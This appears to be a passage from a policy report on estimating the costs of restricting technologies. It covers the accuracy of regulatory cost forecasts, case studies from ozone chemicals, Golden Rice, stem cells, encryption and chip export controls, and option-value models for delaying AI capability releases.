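Finally, the cases are few, and researchers didn't choose them at random. They study rules that have good data, which is why 11 of the 28 studies in the 2021 review concern the sulfur dioxide program. They also favor rules that let companies trade permits or pay a fee. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 working paper were of this kind, and agencies had overestimated costs for seven of them. Morgenstern's project was meant to avoid such selection by examining whole classes of rules, but the data weren't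 good enough. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, came close by examining five of EPA's most expensive rules on toxic air pollution. They found important reductions in emissions from printing and from pulp and paper, but little or none in the other three industries.

Studies cannot compare estimated and actual costs for rules that governments never issued, so they cannot reveal whether an exaggerated estimate killed a proposal. Choosing among proposals causes underestimates, an effect that Harrington and colleagues describe for public works. Suppose two designs for a rule would each cost $100 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. A government that picks the design with the lower estimate will see an $80 million estimate three times out of four, so the estimate for its chosen design averages $90 million. That is 10 percent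 below the actual cost, even though both estimates were unbiased. The error grows as the government compares more designs.

### Which findings apply to AI

Some AI restrictions would impose costs much like those in the studies. A licensing law, for example, might require developers to test their models, keep records and hire auditors. Developers would probably automate part of this work and use one process for all their models, as carmakers did with paint. An estimate that assumes today's methods, applied separately to each model, is therefore likely to overstate the cost per model. The number of models or companies covered is harder to predict, and estimates of it can be far off. California's cost estimate for its automated-decision rules fell by 83 percent when the state narrowed their scope.

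The accuracy of a cost estimate also depends on the form of the rule. Agencies overestimated costs most consistently when companies could choose how to comply, so a law that sets a safety target and leaves the method open may well cost less than expected. A law that depends on an unproven technology is more like the renewable fuel standard. Pachocki's proposed limits are of this second kind, because the restriction would last twice as long as expected if the monitoring research did.

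An analyst would do better to show a range for compliance spending based on past errors than to apply a standard discount. Under the hypothetical ban from the first section, companies would spend an estimated $35 million to comply. If that estimate were as wrong as the worst ones in Simpson's sample, they could actually spend anywhere from about $3 million to $169 million.

These studies don't show whether governments usually overstate the full cost of a ban. They don't measure the value of products that never appear, which is the largest cost of banning a new capability. Harrington and colleagues list slower innovation among the costs that official estimates leave out, and OMB's comparison excludes indirect costs. If the estimates made before and after a rule takes effect both omit a cost, they can match and still be far too low.

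Some causes of error may also work differently for forgone benefits. Innovation lowers the cost of a pollution rule because companies find new ways to comply. Innovation could just as easily raise the cost of banning a capability, because people would have found uses for the product that nobody predicted, as they did with mobile phones. It would lower the cost only if it produced good substitutes. There is also less pressure to correct low estimates. A developer will complain if an agency understates its lost profits, but the future users of an unreleased product don't know what they are losing and won't submit comments.

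The closest cases are 13 pesticide bans or restrictions in OMB's review. EPA underestimated the cost of six, overestimated that of five and got two about right, so there is no sign of a general tendency to overestimate. Where OMB gives figures, the overestimates were off by a factor of 1.5 to 24, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for the underestimates. One likely reason for the largest errors is that farmers coped better without a product than EPA had expected. An AI ban might also cost much less than forecast if users found substitutes. But farmers were already using these pesticides, so EPA had deployment evidence.

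The pesticide cases are even less useful for judging benefits. OMB scored EPA's benefit estimates as accurate in 12 of the 13 cases because a ban removes the pesticide by definition. OMB didn't check whether anyone became healthier. By that standard, a ban on an AI capability would count as a success once the developer withdrew the model, even if criminals switched to another one.

Correcting for past overestimates would change the estimated cost of the invented ban very little, because forgone benefits make up $600 million of the undiscounted total of $640 million.

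| Assumption | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $640m | $360m |
| Compliance and enforcement cost half as much | $620m | $380m |
| Forgone benefits are a third as large | $240m | $760m |
| Forgone benefits are three times as large | $1,840m | −$840m |

Halving compliance and enforcement costs reduces the total cost by only 3 percent. A threefold error in estimating forgone benefits can reverse the result, and the accuracy studies do not show how likely such an error is.

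A government could collect better evidence on its own AI rules. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies decide, when they adopt a rule, which outcomes they will measure, what data they need and which comparison group they will use. They also suggest looking for rules that take effect at different times in different places, since places where a rule has not yet taken effect show what would have happened without it. An AI licensing law could allow the same comparison by admitting groups of users in stages. Evaluations would have to come sooner than they have for pollution rules, where the newest rule in Fraas and colleagues' 2021 review dates from 2010.

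## What happened after earlier technologies were banned or paused

Researchers have studied a few technology restrictions closely enough to compare forecasts with later events. Five are useful here: the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, moratoria on genetically modified crops, limits on federal funding for stem cell research, and US export controls on encryption and on advanced chips. Some fell well short of a ban, but each kept a technology from people who would otherwise have used it.

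### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Refrigerators, foams and electronics factories relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) when scientists found that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required those countries to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996.

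In *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, Hammitt (2000) compared forecasts of the marginal cost of limiting CFCs in the United States with costs calculated from market prices. The marginal cost is the cost of giving up one more kilogram. It can be calculated from prices because, when a government caps supply, the price rises until enough users find it cheaper to switch to something else. The price increase therefore equals the cost of switching for the last user who switches.

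Suppose a country uses 100 million kilograms of a chemical a year, and the government halves the supply, which raises the price by $4 a kilogram. If switching costs rise steadily from zero to $4 a kilogram, they average $2, so giving up 50 million kilograms costs society $100 million a year. The remaining users also pay $200 million more a year, but that is a transfer to the producers, or to the government if it taxes the chemical.

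Hammitt found errors in both directions. Forecasts from May 1986, before the protocol, were substantially too high for CFC-11, mostly a foaming agent, and CFC-12, the refrigerant in car air conditioners. They were modestly too low for CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics. Forecasts from August 1988 appear to have been too low. Reviews with only one overall result for each rule's total cost, like that of Harrington and colleagues, would not show these differences. An analyst who lowered the 1988 forecasts because the 1986 forecasts for the two most familiar CFCs had been too high would have made the 1988 forecasts less accurate.

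Opponents of the phase-out expected very large costs. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, forecast costs of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade in American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. More than ten years after the protocol, Lieberman argued in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, written for the same group, that the costs had been substantial and the threat to the ozone layer less serious than first thought. Hammitt's results can't settle the dispute over the total cost, because they concern the cost per kilogram and the institute's forecast covers a whole industry.

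Market prices also don't reflect side effects. Many users of CFCs switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. The switch was still an improvement, because CFCs warm the climate as well.

### Genetically modified crops

Farmers in the Americas were growing genetically modified (GM) crops widely by the late 1990s, while most of Europe and Africa kept them out. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent on average. Countries that banned the crops didn't necessarily miss out on gains that large, because the farmers who adopted them were probably those with the most to gain.

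Australia's regulator approved GM canola in 2003, but the main growing states blocked it until 2008 or 2010 for fear of losing export customers. Scott Biden, Stuart Smyth and Darren Hudson estimated in 2018 that the moratoria had reduced canola production by 1.1 million tonnes and cost farmers A$486 million between 2004 and 2014. They used the spread of GM canola in Canada to model what Australian farmers would have done without the moratoria. By 2015, however, GM varieties covered only about a fifth of Australia's canola area, compared with more than nine-tenths of Canada's, so the estimate depends heavily on how far the modeler scales down the Canadian figures.

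Golden Rice is a harder case because no country had approved it when economists estimated the cost of delay. Two added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India lost by not introducing the rice in 2002. They took the benefits from an earlier ex ante study and used its pessimistic scenario. They assumed that use would spread gradually, discounted at 3 percent a year and valued each year of healthy life at $500. On those assumptions the program was worth $2.76 billion at the start of 2002. The cost of a delay of T years follows directly from the program's value V and the discount rate r:

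Loss = V × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T)

A ten-year delay at a 3 percent discount rate removes 26 percent of the value, which is $707 million or about 1.4 million discounted years of healthy life. The percentage would be the same for any program with that delay and discount rate, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on V. The dollar figure also depends on the low value given to a year of healthy life. At $1,500 a year, the loss would be about $2.1 billion.

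The paper's other main figure, $199 million a year, is an estimate of the cost the Indian government must have feared from the rice for the delay to make sense. People can easily misread it as India's annual loss. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed the government saw an even chance that its fears were unfounded and expected to wait ten years on average to find out. Under these assumptions, the feared cost came to $1.7 billion, which they spread over ten years to get the annual figure. In the optimistic scenario, the same calculation gives $11.6 billion. Nobody directly observed how large a cost the government feared.

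The weakest assumption is the launch date. Researchers had a prototype of Golden Rice in 1999, but versions range from 1.6 to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the richer ones came later. In 2016 Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued that breeders still lacked a variety that yielded well enough in Philippine trials, so opponents couldn't be responsible for the whole delay. If no usable variety could have been ready before 2010, regulation would account for only two of the ten years, and the loss would fall from $707 million to about $125 million.

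EcoNexus (2003) called Golden Rice a diversion from cheap measures that could improve people's diets almost immediately. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that supplements and fortified foods had been available for years without solving the problem. Greenpeace had claimed that a two-year-old would need to eat about three kilograms of the rice a day. Wesseler and Zilberman cite trials in which a much smaller amount supplied most of a child's vitamin A needs. A journal retracted one of those trials in 2015 because of failings in ethical approval and consent, but Greenpeace's figure is still unsound because it assumed that the child got no vitamin A from any other source.

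The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy's *Missing the Story on Golden Rice* argues that the dispute is really about who controls the technology and what farmers can grow. This objection doesn't challenge the health estimate, but it identifies a harm the model leaves out. In *Golden Rice*, a reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2017) maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars. Those losses exceed their pessimistic estimate for India, although a total covering more countries and years could be larger. The Philippines approved the rice for commercial growing in 2021, which might have provided some real evidence, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

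### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos and can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on them, but only on cell lines that already existed. Laboratories could still use state and private money to work on new lines, as long as they kept that work separate from federally funded research. Newspapers and scientific journals warned that the United States would fall behind, but nobody seems to have quantified the expected loss.

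*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to measure how the 2001 limits on US federal funding affected American research on human embryonic stem cells. It started with 16 important early papers on these cells and 51 on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also emerged in 1998. It then counted the later papers that cited each group, separating American from foreign authors. RNA interference showed how the American share of a promising new field would have changed without the limits.

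In an invented example, American and foreign scientists each publish 50 papers that build on the stem cell work in the year before the policy. A few years later, American scientists publish 60 and foreign scientists publish 120, so the ratio of American to foreign papers falls from 1 to 0.5. If the same ratio in RNA interference stays at 1, the estimated effect of the policy is a 50 percent loss, even though the number of American papers grew.

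| Period | US stem cell research relative to the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% |
| 2002–2003 | −59% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Scientists at the 25 leading American universities had almost completely recovered, but those at other institutions had not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

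The drop in 2001 is hard to attribute to the August decision, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put applications for federal grants on hold. If they are right, the prospect of a restriction did harm before the restriction existed, and an analyst who starts counting harm when a rule takes effect will miss it. Alternatively, American scientists may already have been losing ground for another reason.

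Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, instead found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of the 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells through 2010, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research.

The two studies disagree mainly because they cover different periods. The field produced only 42 papers in its first five years, about 2 percent of Vakili and colleagues' total, so a severe loss in those years would barely change their average. Their result is good evidence that the field recovered but weak evidence against the early loss, and they also note an early lag.

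States helped the recovery by spending $250 million on this research in 2007, and some of that money would otherwise have gone to something else. Research also became concentrated in a few places, with California alone producing 30 percent of American papers. Countries that restricted the research itself fell further behind than the United States did, producing 11 percent of the papers on embryonic stem cells compared with 25 percent of those on RNA interference.

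None of these figures measures the value of the lost research. A count of papers doesn't distinguish a two-year delay to a paper that leads nowhere, which does very little harm, from the same delay to a treatment, which could lead to deaths.

### Encryption exports

For most of the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997, a graduate student found a 40-bit key in less than four hours.

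Trade groups produced several forecasts of lost sales. Most appear in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council assessment by an expert committee. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, produced another in 1998, which a Stanford University page on the controversy summarizes.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Amount |
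|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association survey | Known losses in 1993 | $0.16bn |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Company revenue at risk | $6bn–$9bn |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Encryption products in 2000 | $3bn–$6bn |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Associated computer systems in 2000 | $30bn–$60bn |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Losses over 1998–2002, including spillovers | $35bn–$95bn |

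The forecasts differ widely mainly because they count different things. If a customer rejects an American word processor because its encryption is weak, the company may lose the price of the whole program, although encryption is a small part of what it does. It is also hard to tell which sales the controls prevented. A foreign customer might never ask an American company for a bid, either to avoid the licensing process or because American products cost too much. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market "to within a factor of more than 100", and warned against basing policy on any single figure. It still thought the bottom of the range, a few hundred million dollars a year, was worth taking seriously because the market was growing.

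Lost sales also overstate what the country loses, since the workers and equipment that would have supplied them can produce something else. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, used studies of other trade measures to put the loss to the economy at 5 to 35 percent of lost export sales. Applying that range to the Computer Systems Policy Project's combined forecast of $33 billion to $66 billion gives a loss of about $1.7 billion to $23 billion. This adjustment is probably too large for software. Making another copy costs almost nothing, so a lost sale frees few resources and most of its price is lost profit.

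The controls also affected people they weren't meant to cover. Americans could legally use encryption of any strength, but companies preferred to sell one version of a product everywhere. The National Research Council reports that far more Americans used the exportable version of the Netscape browser, which they could download, than the stronger version sold in shops. A forecast of lost exports would not include the resulting harm to American users. Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015, 15 years after companies had stopped needing weak "export-grade" encryption, researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to fall back on it because it was still present in their software.

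The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in steps, which are listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. The Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reported that the new policy seemed to have satisfied the industry.

There is little evidence on what companies gained when the encryption controls ended. The Economic Strategy Institute's forecast ran to 2002 but assumed that the restrictions would continue, so it was never tested. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat* credits the end of the controls with preparing for the growth of the internet economy in the early 2000s, but a technology boom and crash in the same years make the effect hard to isolate in sales figures, and no study appears to have done so. Researchers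 could observe foreign supply, and Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* that development outside the United States was continuing and had spread to more countries. That suggests the controls were losing their effect on foreign users while still costing American companies sales, although foreign companies might have entered such a fast-growing market anyway.

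### Advanced chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In August, Nvidia had warned that an earlier license requirement put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. The Boston Consulting Group had forecast in 2020 that a complete ban on selling chips to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37 percent of their revenue.

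Reported sales don't show losses on that scale in the first years. Lam's sales in China fell from about $5.3 billion in the year to June 2022 to $4.5 billion in the next, then rose to $6.3 billion. Nvidia's sales in China rose from $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023 to $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025. The government hadn't imposed the complete ban that the Boston Consulting Group had modeled, and Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell there. World demand for AI chips also grew sharply. Some Chinese companies probably bought machines early because they expected tighter rules, so the controls may have increased Lam's sales for a time.

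In April 2025 the US government extended the license requirement to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it couldn't use elsewhere. A company that can sell the same chip to another customer loses much less. An analyst estimating the cost of a control should therefore ask how much the restricted customers would have bought and whether the seller can sell the product to someone else.

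The most careful study of American suppliers comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva published it in 2024. They looked at what happened to American companies when the government put export controls on their Chinese customers, in many cases before October 2022. They compared each supplier's share price with the price that the movement of the wider market would predict:

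Abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

The suppliers lost an average of 2.5 percent of their market value in the days around the announcement, or about $130 billion in total. They also became less profitable, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks. They dropped some Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or friendly countries.

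The $130 billion is a one-time fall in market value, equivalent at a 7 percent discount rate to losing about $9 billion a year forever. It reflects investors' forecasts of future profits, which may have been wrong. Some of the lost profit could have gone to other companies, and the figure leaves out any benefit to national security. Still, the later falls in profit and employment suggest that investors had some reason to expect lower profits.

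The evidence on how the controls affected China is much more disputed. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others share it. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that countries respond to controls by developing replacements, and cites Huawei's use of Chinese-made 5G chips. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* accepts that controls make an opponent's programs more expensive and its products less capable, but argues that these effects are too small to give the United States an advantage or to make up for the damage the controls do.

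Supporters of the embargo on advanced chips point to the shortage of chips in China. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo, not money. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

Both sides could be right, because controls can slow Chinese AI companies for several years while also giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The three-month lag of the best Chinese open-weight model in December 2026 shows that the controls didn't keep China far behind, but there might have been no lag without them. China had also made domestic chips a national priority years before 2022, so it would have replaced some American chips even without the controls.

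A partial reversal of the chip restrictions could eventually provide better evidence. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. If those customers choose the H200 over Huawei's chips at similar prices, the domestic substitutes are still worse. Weak sales would prove less, because Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying American chips.

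### How to measure a ban afterwards

All of these studies have to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. The simplest way is to compare with a place that didn't have it. When Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country for most of April 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered.

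If no single country is a good match, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several unrestricted places. They choose the weights so that the average matches the restricted place as closely as possible before the rule, and then compare the two afterwards:

Effect in year t = Y(t) − Σ wⱼ × Yⱼ(t)

Y is the outcome in the restricted place, Yⱼ is the outcome in comparison place j, and wⱼ is that place's weight. Kreitmeir and Raschky used this method to show that Italians turned to tools that bypass the block, which helps explain the quick recovery.

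The method matches countries on their past use of a technology, but use of an unreleased capability is zero everywhere. Every possible set of weights therefore fits perfectly, and researchers can't tell from the data which is right. They would have to match countries on something else, such as how quickly their people adopted earlier AI products.

Places used for comparison can also respond to the restriction. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine saw American reluctance as an opportunity. If a ban lowers output by 10 percent at home and raises it by 10 percent abroad, a study comparing the two will estimate a domestic loss of 18 percent, nearly double the true loss. Comparisons with other fields can have the same problem. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cell research as the comparison, most of the estimated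 effect disappeared, probably because scientists had moved into that field from embryonic work.

Governments sometimes create a comparison group by accident when they drop items from a planned restriction. In 2007 the United States listed 77 types of product whose export to China it planned to control for military reasons, then dropped 18 of them. Researchers can compare the dropped products with the controlled ones, since both were candidates for the same rule. The match isn't perfect, because officials dropped products partly for having less military relevance.

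Researchers can also compare places that adopt or lift a ban at different times, as the Australian states did. This comparison can give the wrong answer when the effect grows over time. Suppose state A lifts its ban in year 1, and its output is 10 units higher than it would have been under the ban that year, 20 units higher in year 2 and 30 in year 3. State B lifts its ban in year 3 and immediately gains 10 units. If a researcher uses A as the comparison for B, both gain 10 units between years 2 and 3, so lifting the ban in B appears to have had no effect. Comparing B only with states that still have the ban avoids this error, but eventually there may be none left.

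A restriction that applies everywhere leaves no unrestricted country to compare against. Anthropic, for example, responded to the June 2026 controls by disabling its two models worldwide. Hammitt didn't need a comparison country for CFCs because he could use their market price, but that only works if people can still buy some of the product.

These methods can measure harms as well as costs, but only harms that occur often enough to count. For the ozone layer, scientists had to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol. In a 2009 simulation led by NASA, two-thirds of the ozone disappeared by 2065. Measurements of chlorine in the atmosphere support the physics behind the estimate, which makes it unusually credible. Most of the evidence about the benefits of encryption controls is classified. Supporters of the stem cell policy objected to destroying embryos, and a count of papers or patients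 can't show whether preventing that was worth the loss.

### Which restrictions turned out costly

| Case | Had people used the product before the rule? | Best evidence on cost | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, widely | Market prices | Side effects of substitutes |
| Golden Rice | No | Modeled loss of life years | Whether the rice would have worked in use |
| Stem cells | In research only | Citations and numbers of papers | Value of the lost research |
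| Encryption | Yes | Forecasts of lost sales | Actual gains after relaxation |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Share prices, profits and jobs | Long-term effect on Chinese technology |

The less a product has been used, the weaker the evidence about what people lose when it is banned. CFC users showed how much switching would cost them each time they bought CFCs or stopped buying them. Nobody had eaten Golden Rice as part of a normal diet, so the estimate of its benefits could be far too high or too low, with no data from actual use to correct it. A large estimated loss from banning an unreleased product therefore doesn't show that the ban did more harm than banning a familiar one.

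Where researchers could measure the loss from a restriction, it was smaller for people who had another way to do the same thing. The American restriction on stem cell research applied only to federal funds, so leading universities could raise private money and others could work with foreign laboratories. Countries that restricted the research by law lost more of it than the United States did, and Australian canola farmers had no legal way around their states' moratoria. For an AI capability, this suggests asking who could legally use a substitute as well as how soon one would exist.

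The restrictions that caused the largest losses also tended to be broad or long. Encryption controls weakened products for users the government did not want to restrict. Companies that supplied Chinese firms subject to controls also lost business with other Chinese customers. The loss from Golden Rice grew with each year it went unapproved, while American stem cell research had mostly recovered within six years of the decision. A review date limits losses that grow over time only if officials are willing to lift the restriction when that date arrives.

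Exaggerated forecasts came mostly from companies and groups that opposed the restrictions, and many wrongly counted all lost revenue as a loss to society. But 1988 forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs were too low, and predictions of lost stem cell research were right for several years. These five cases were chosen because someone had studied them, so they can't show how often bans turn out to be cheap or expensive. They leave out failed restrictions that nobody evaluated and promising products that disappeared without anyone noticing.

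## Estimating the value of waiting for more evidence

A government that doesn't yet know how much a ban would cost may prefer to hold a capability back for a while and decide later. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed it in 1974, using the decision whether to develop a natural area. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness if people come to value it more after it has been developed. Arrow and Fisher concluded that analysts should reduce the expected benefit of an irreversible choice, even for a society that isn't averse to risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that analysts who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

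Waiting is worth more when the choice is hard to reverse and useful information is expected. If a government can easily undo a release, it can allow the release now and change its mind later. Waiting only postpones the same decision if the government will know no more next year than it does today.

Releasing an AI capability and restricting it can both be hard to undo. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and the harm from a hosted model may be permanent even if the company switches it off. Under a restriction, customers may move to a rival and never return, developers may abandon a line of work, and an agency set up to enforce a temporary rule has reasons to keep it. Option value therefore doesn't automatically favor restriction, and an analyst has to estimate how hard each choice would be to reverse.

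### A two-period example

Suppose a capability would yield benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 15 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it in either period causes a loss of 100. Nobody can withdraw it after release, and to keep the arithmetic simple there is no discounting. Releasing it now is worth:

2 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = 5

Suppose instead that the government waits one period for a perfect test and releases the capability only if it is safe. The first period's benefit is gone, but so is the risk:

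0.85 × 10 = 8.5

Waiting is better by 3.5. Now suppose that the test catches only half of dangerous capabilities. There is an 85 percent chance that the capability is safe and yields 10, a 7.5 percent chance that the test catches the danger, and a 7.5 percent chance that the government releases a dangerous capability by mistake:

0.85 × 10 + 0.075 × 0 + 0.075 × (10 − 100) = 1.75

Waiting for the weaker test is worse than releasing immediately. To find how good the test has to be, write b for the benefit per period, p for the chance of danger, L for the loss and q for the share of dangerous cases the test catches:

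Release now = 2b − pL

Wait = (1 − p)b + p(1 − q)(b − L)

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

Wait − release now = pq(L − b) − b

The government loses b for certain by waiting. In return it has a chance of pq of avoiding the loss, though it also gives up the second period's benefit when it does. Waiting wins if:

q > b / (p(L − b)) = 10 / (0.15 × 90) ≈ 0.74

The test must catch about 74 percent of dangerous capabilities and let most safe ones through. If it catches every dangerous capability but blocks a share f of safe ones, waiting is worth 8.5 × (1 − f), which falls below 5 once f exceeds about 41 percent.

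Keeping a restriction after it is no longer needed has the same effect as a false alarm. If there is an 80 percent chance that officials keep the restriction after a perfect test has shown that the capability is safe, waiting is worth only 1.7. Now suppose that a dangerous capability does harm of 50 per period instead of 100 at once, that the harm is obvious, and that the government can end it by withdrawing the capability after one period. Releasing now is then worth 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (10 − 50) = 11, which is more than waiting for a perfect test is worth.

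| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, no way back | 5 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 8.5 |
| Wait for a test that catches half | 1.75 |
| Wait for a perfect test, with an 80% chance that the restriction stays anyway | 1.7 |
| Release now, withdraw after one period if harmful | 11 |

### If evidence comes with time

The example assumes that a test is available. Economists who have modeled AI adoption disagree mainly about where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence arrives over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

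In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous misuses. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. In the numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent at the start, a disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back.

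Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the rate at which disasters arrive (here 0.05 a year), the odds fall steadily:

μ(t) / (1 − μ(t)) = [μ(0) / (1 − μ(0))] × e^(−λt)

The 20 percent falls to 19.2 percent after one year, 8.4 percent after 20 years, and 3.3 percent after 40 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best policy is to adopt a new technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. They give two reasons why the faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and most of its benefits lie so far in the future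 that a short delay hardly reduces them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

The 40 and 60 years depend on an assumption that favors waiting. Both technologies start at the same quality, so early adopters would gain almost nothing from switching. A government would give up far more by delaying an AI capability that already does a job much better than existing tools. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress that their parameter values are hugely uncertain.

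### If evidence comes only from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that evidence of harm comes from using AI. A planner chooses how widely people use AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of potential use that the planner allowed, so the planner learns nothing if they allow no use.

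Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 50 per period. The planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without learning, use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10/50, or 20 percent. Suppose the chance is 30 percent. Full use in the first period then has an expected loss of 5, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 70 percent chance that AI proves safe and yields 10 in the second period, which is worth 6.3 today. The expected total is a gain of 1.3, so the planner should accept the early loss.

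In general, if the planner can reverse adoption, full use is worthwhile when the chance of harm μ is below this threshold, where d is the damage and δ is the discount factor:

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With these numbers the threshold is about 32 percent. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.)

If nobody can reverse adoption, the same planner should be much more careful, allowing full use only when the chance of harm is below about 12 percent. At 20 percent, the best choice is to allow half of potential use in the first period, which gives a 50 percent chance of discovering harm while leaving half of the economy uncommitted.

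Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms without any public use, and compares how each way of learning should change adoption in the first period:

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

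An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without further evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly belongs in the bottom right of the table. They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn about misuse, but leave that case to future work.

### What tests and use can each reveal

Whether harms can be discovered without deployment is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can show what a model can do. The biology trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices with physical laboratory work, and it put a rough upper limit on that help before anyone had been harmed by it. Society also accepts advance testing of drugs and buildings. Gans thinks such testing works best when the product behaves in the laboratory as it will in the world.

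Tests are much less informative when the harm depends on how people react. A laboratory test could have shown that the AI tutors explained school work competently, but not that students in Tennessee would rarely open them. Gans makes a similar point about education, where generative AI might demotivate students at first but help them once teaching has changed. A test before release would detect only the first effect.

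A weakness in the case for learning from use is that it assumes the harm will be visible. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that a capability is dangerous. If a dangerous capability has a 90 percent chance of causing a visible incident within a year, a year without an incident lowers the probability of danger to 1.7 percent. If a dangerous capability instead has a 1 percent chance of causing an epidemic each year, a year without an epidemic lowers that probability only to 14.9 percent. Wide release provides almost no evidence about such a risk until the epidemic happens, and by then the government can't reverse the harm.

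OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the only way to address even serious risks is to "ship product and learn". That is reasonable advice for fraud, poor tutoring or unreliable software, which cause frequent but limited losses, but not for help with biological weapons, where the evidence from use would arrive too late.

### Releasing to a few users first

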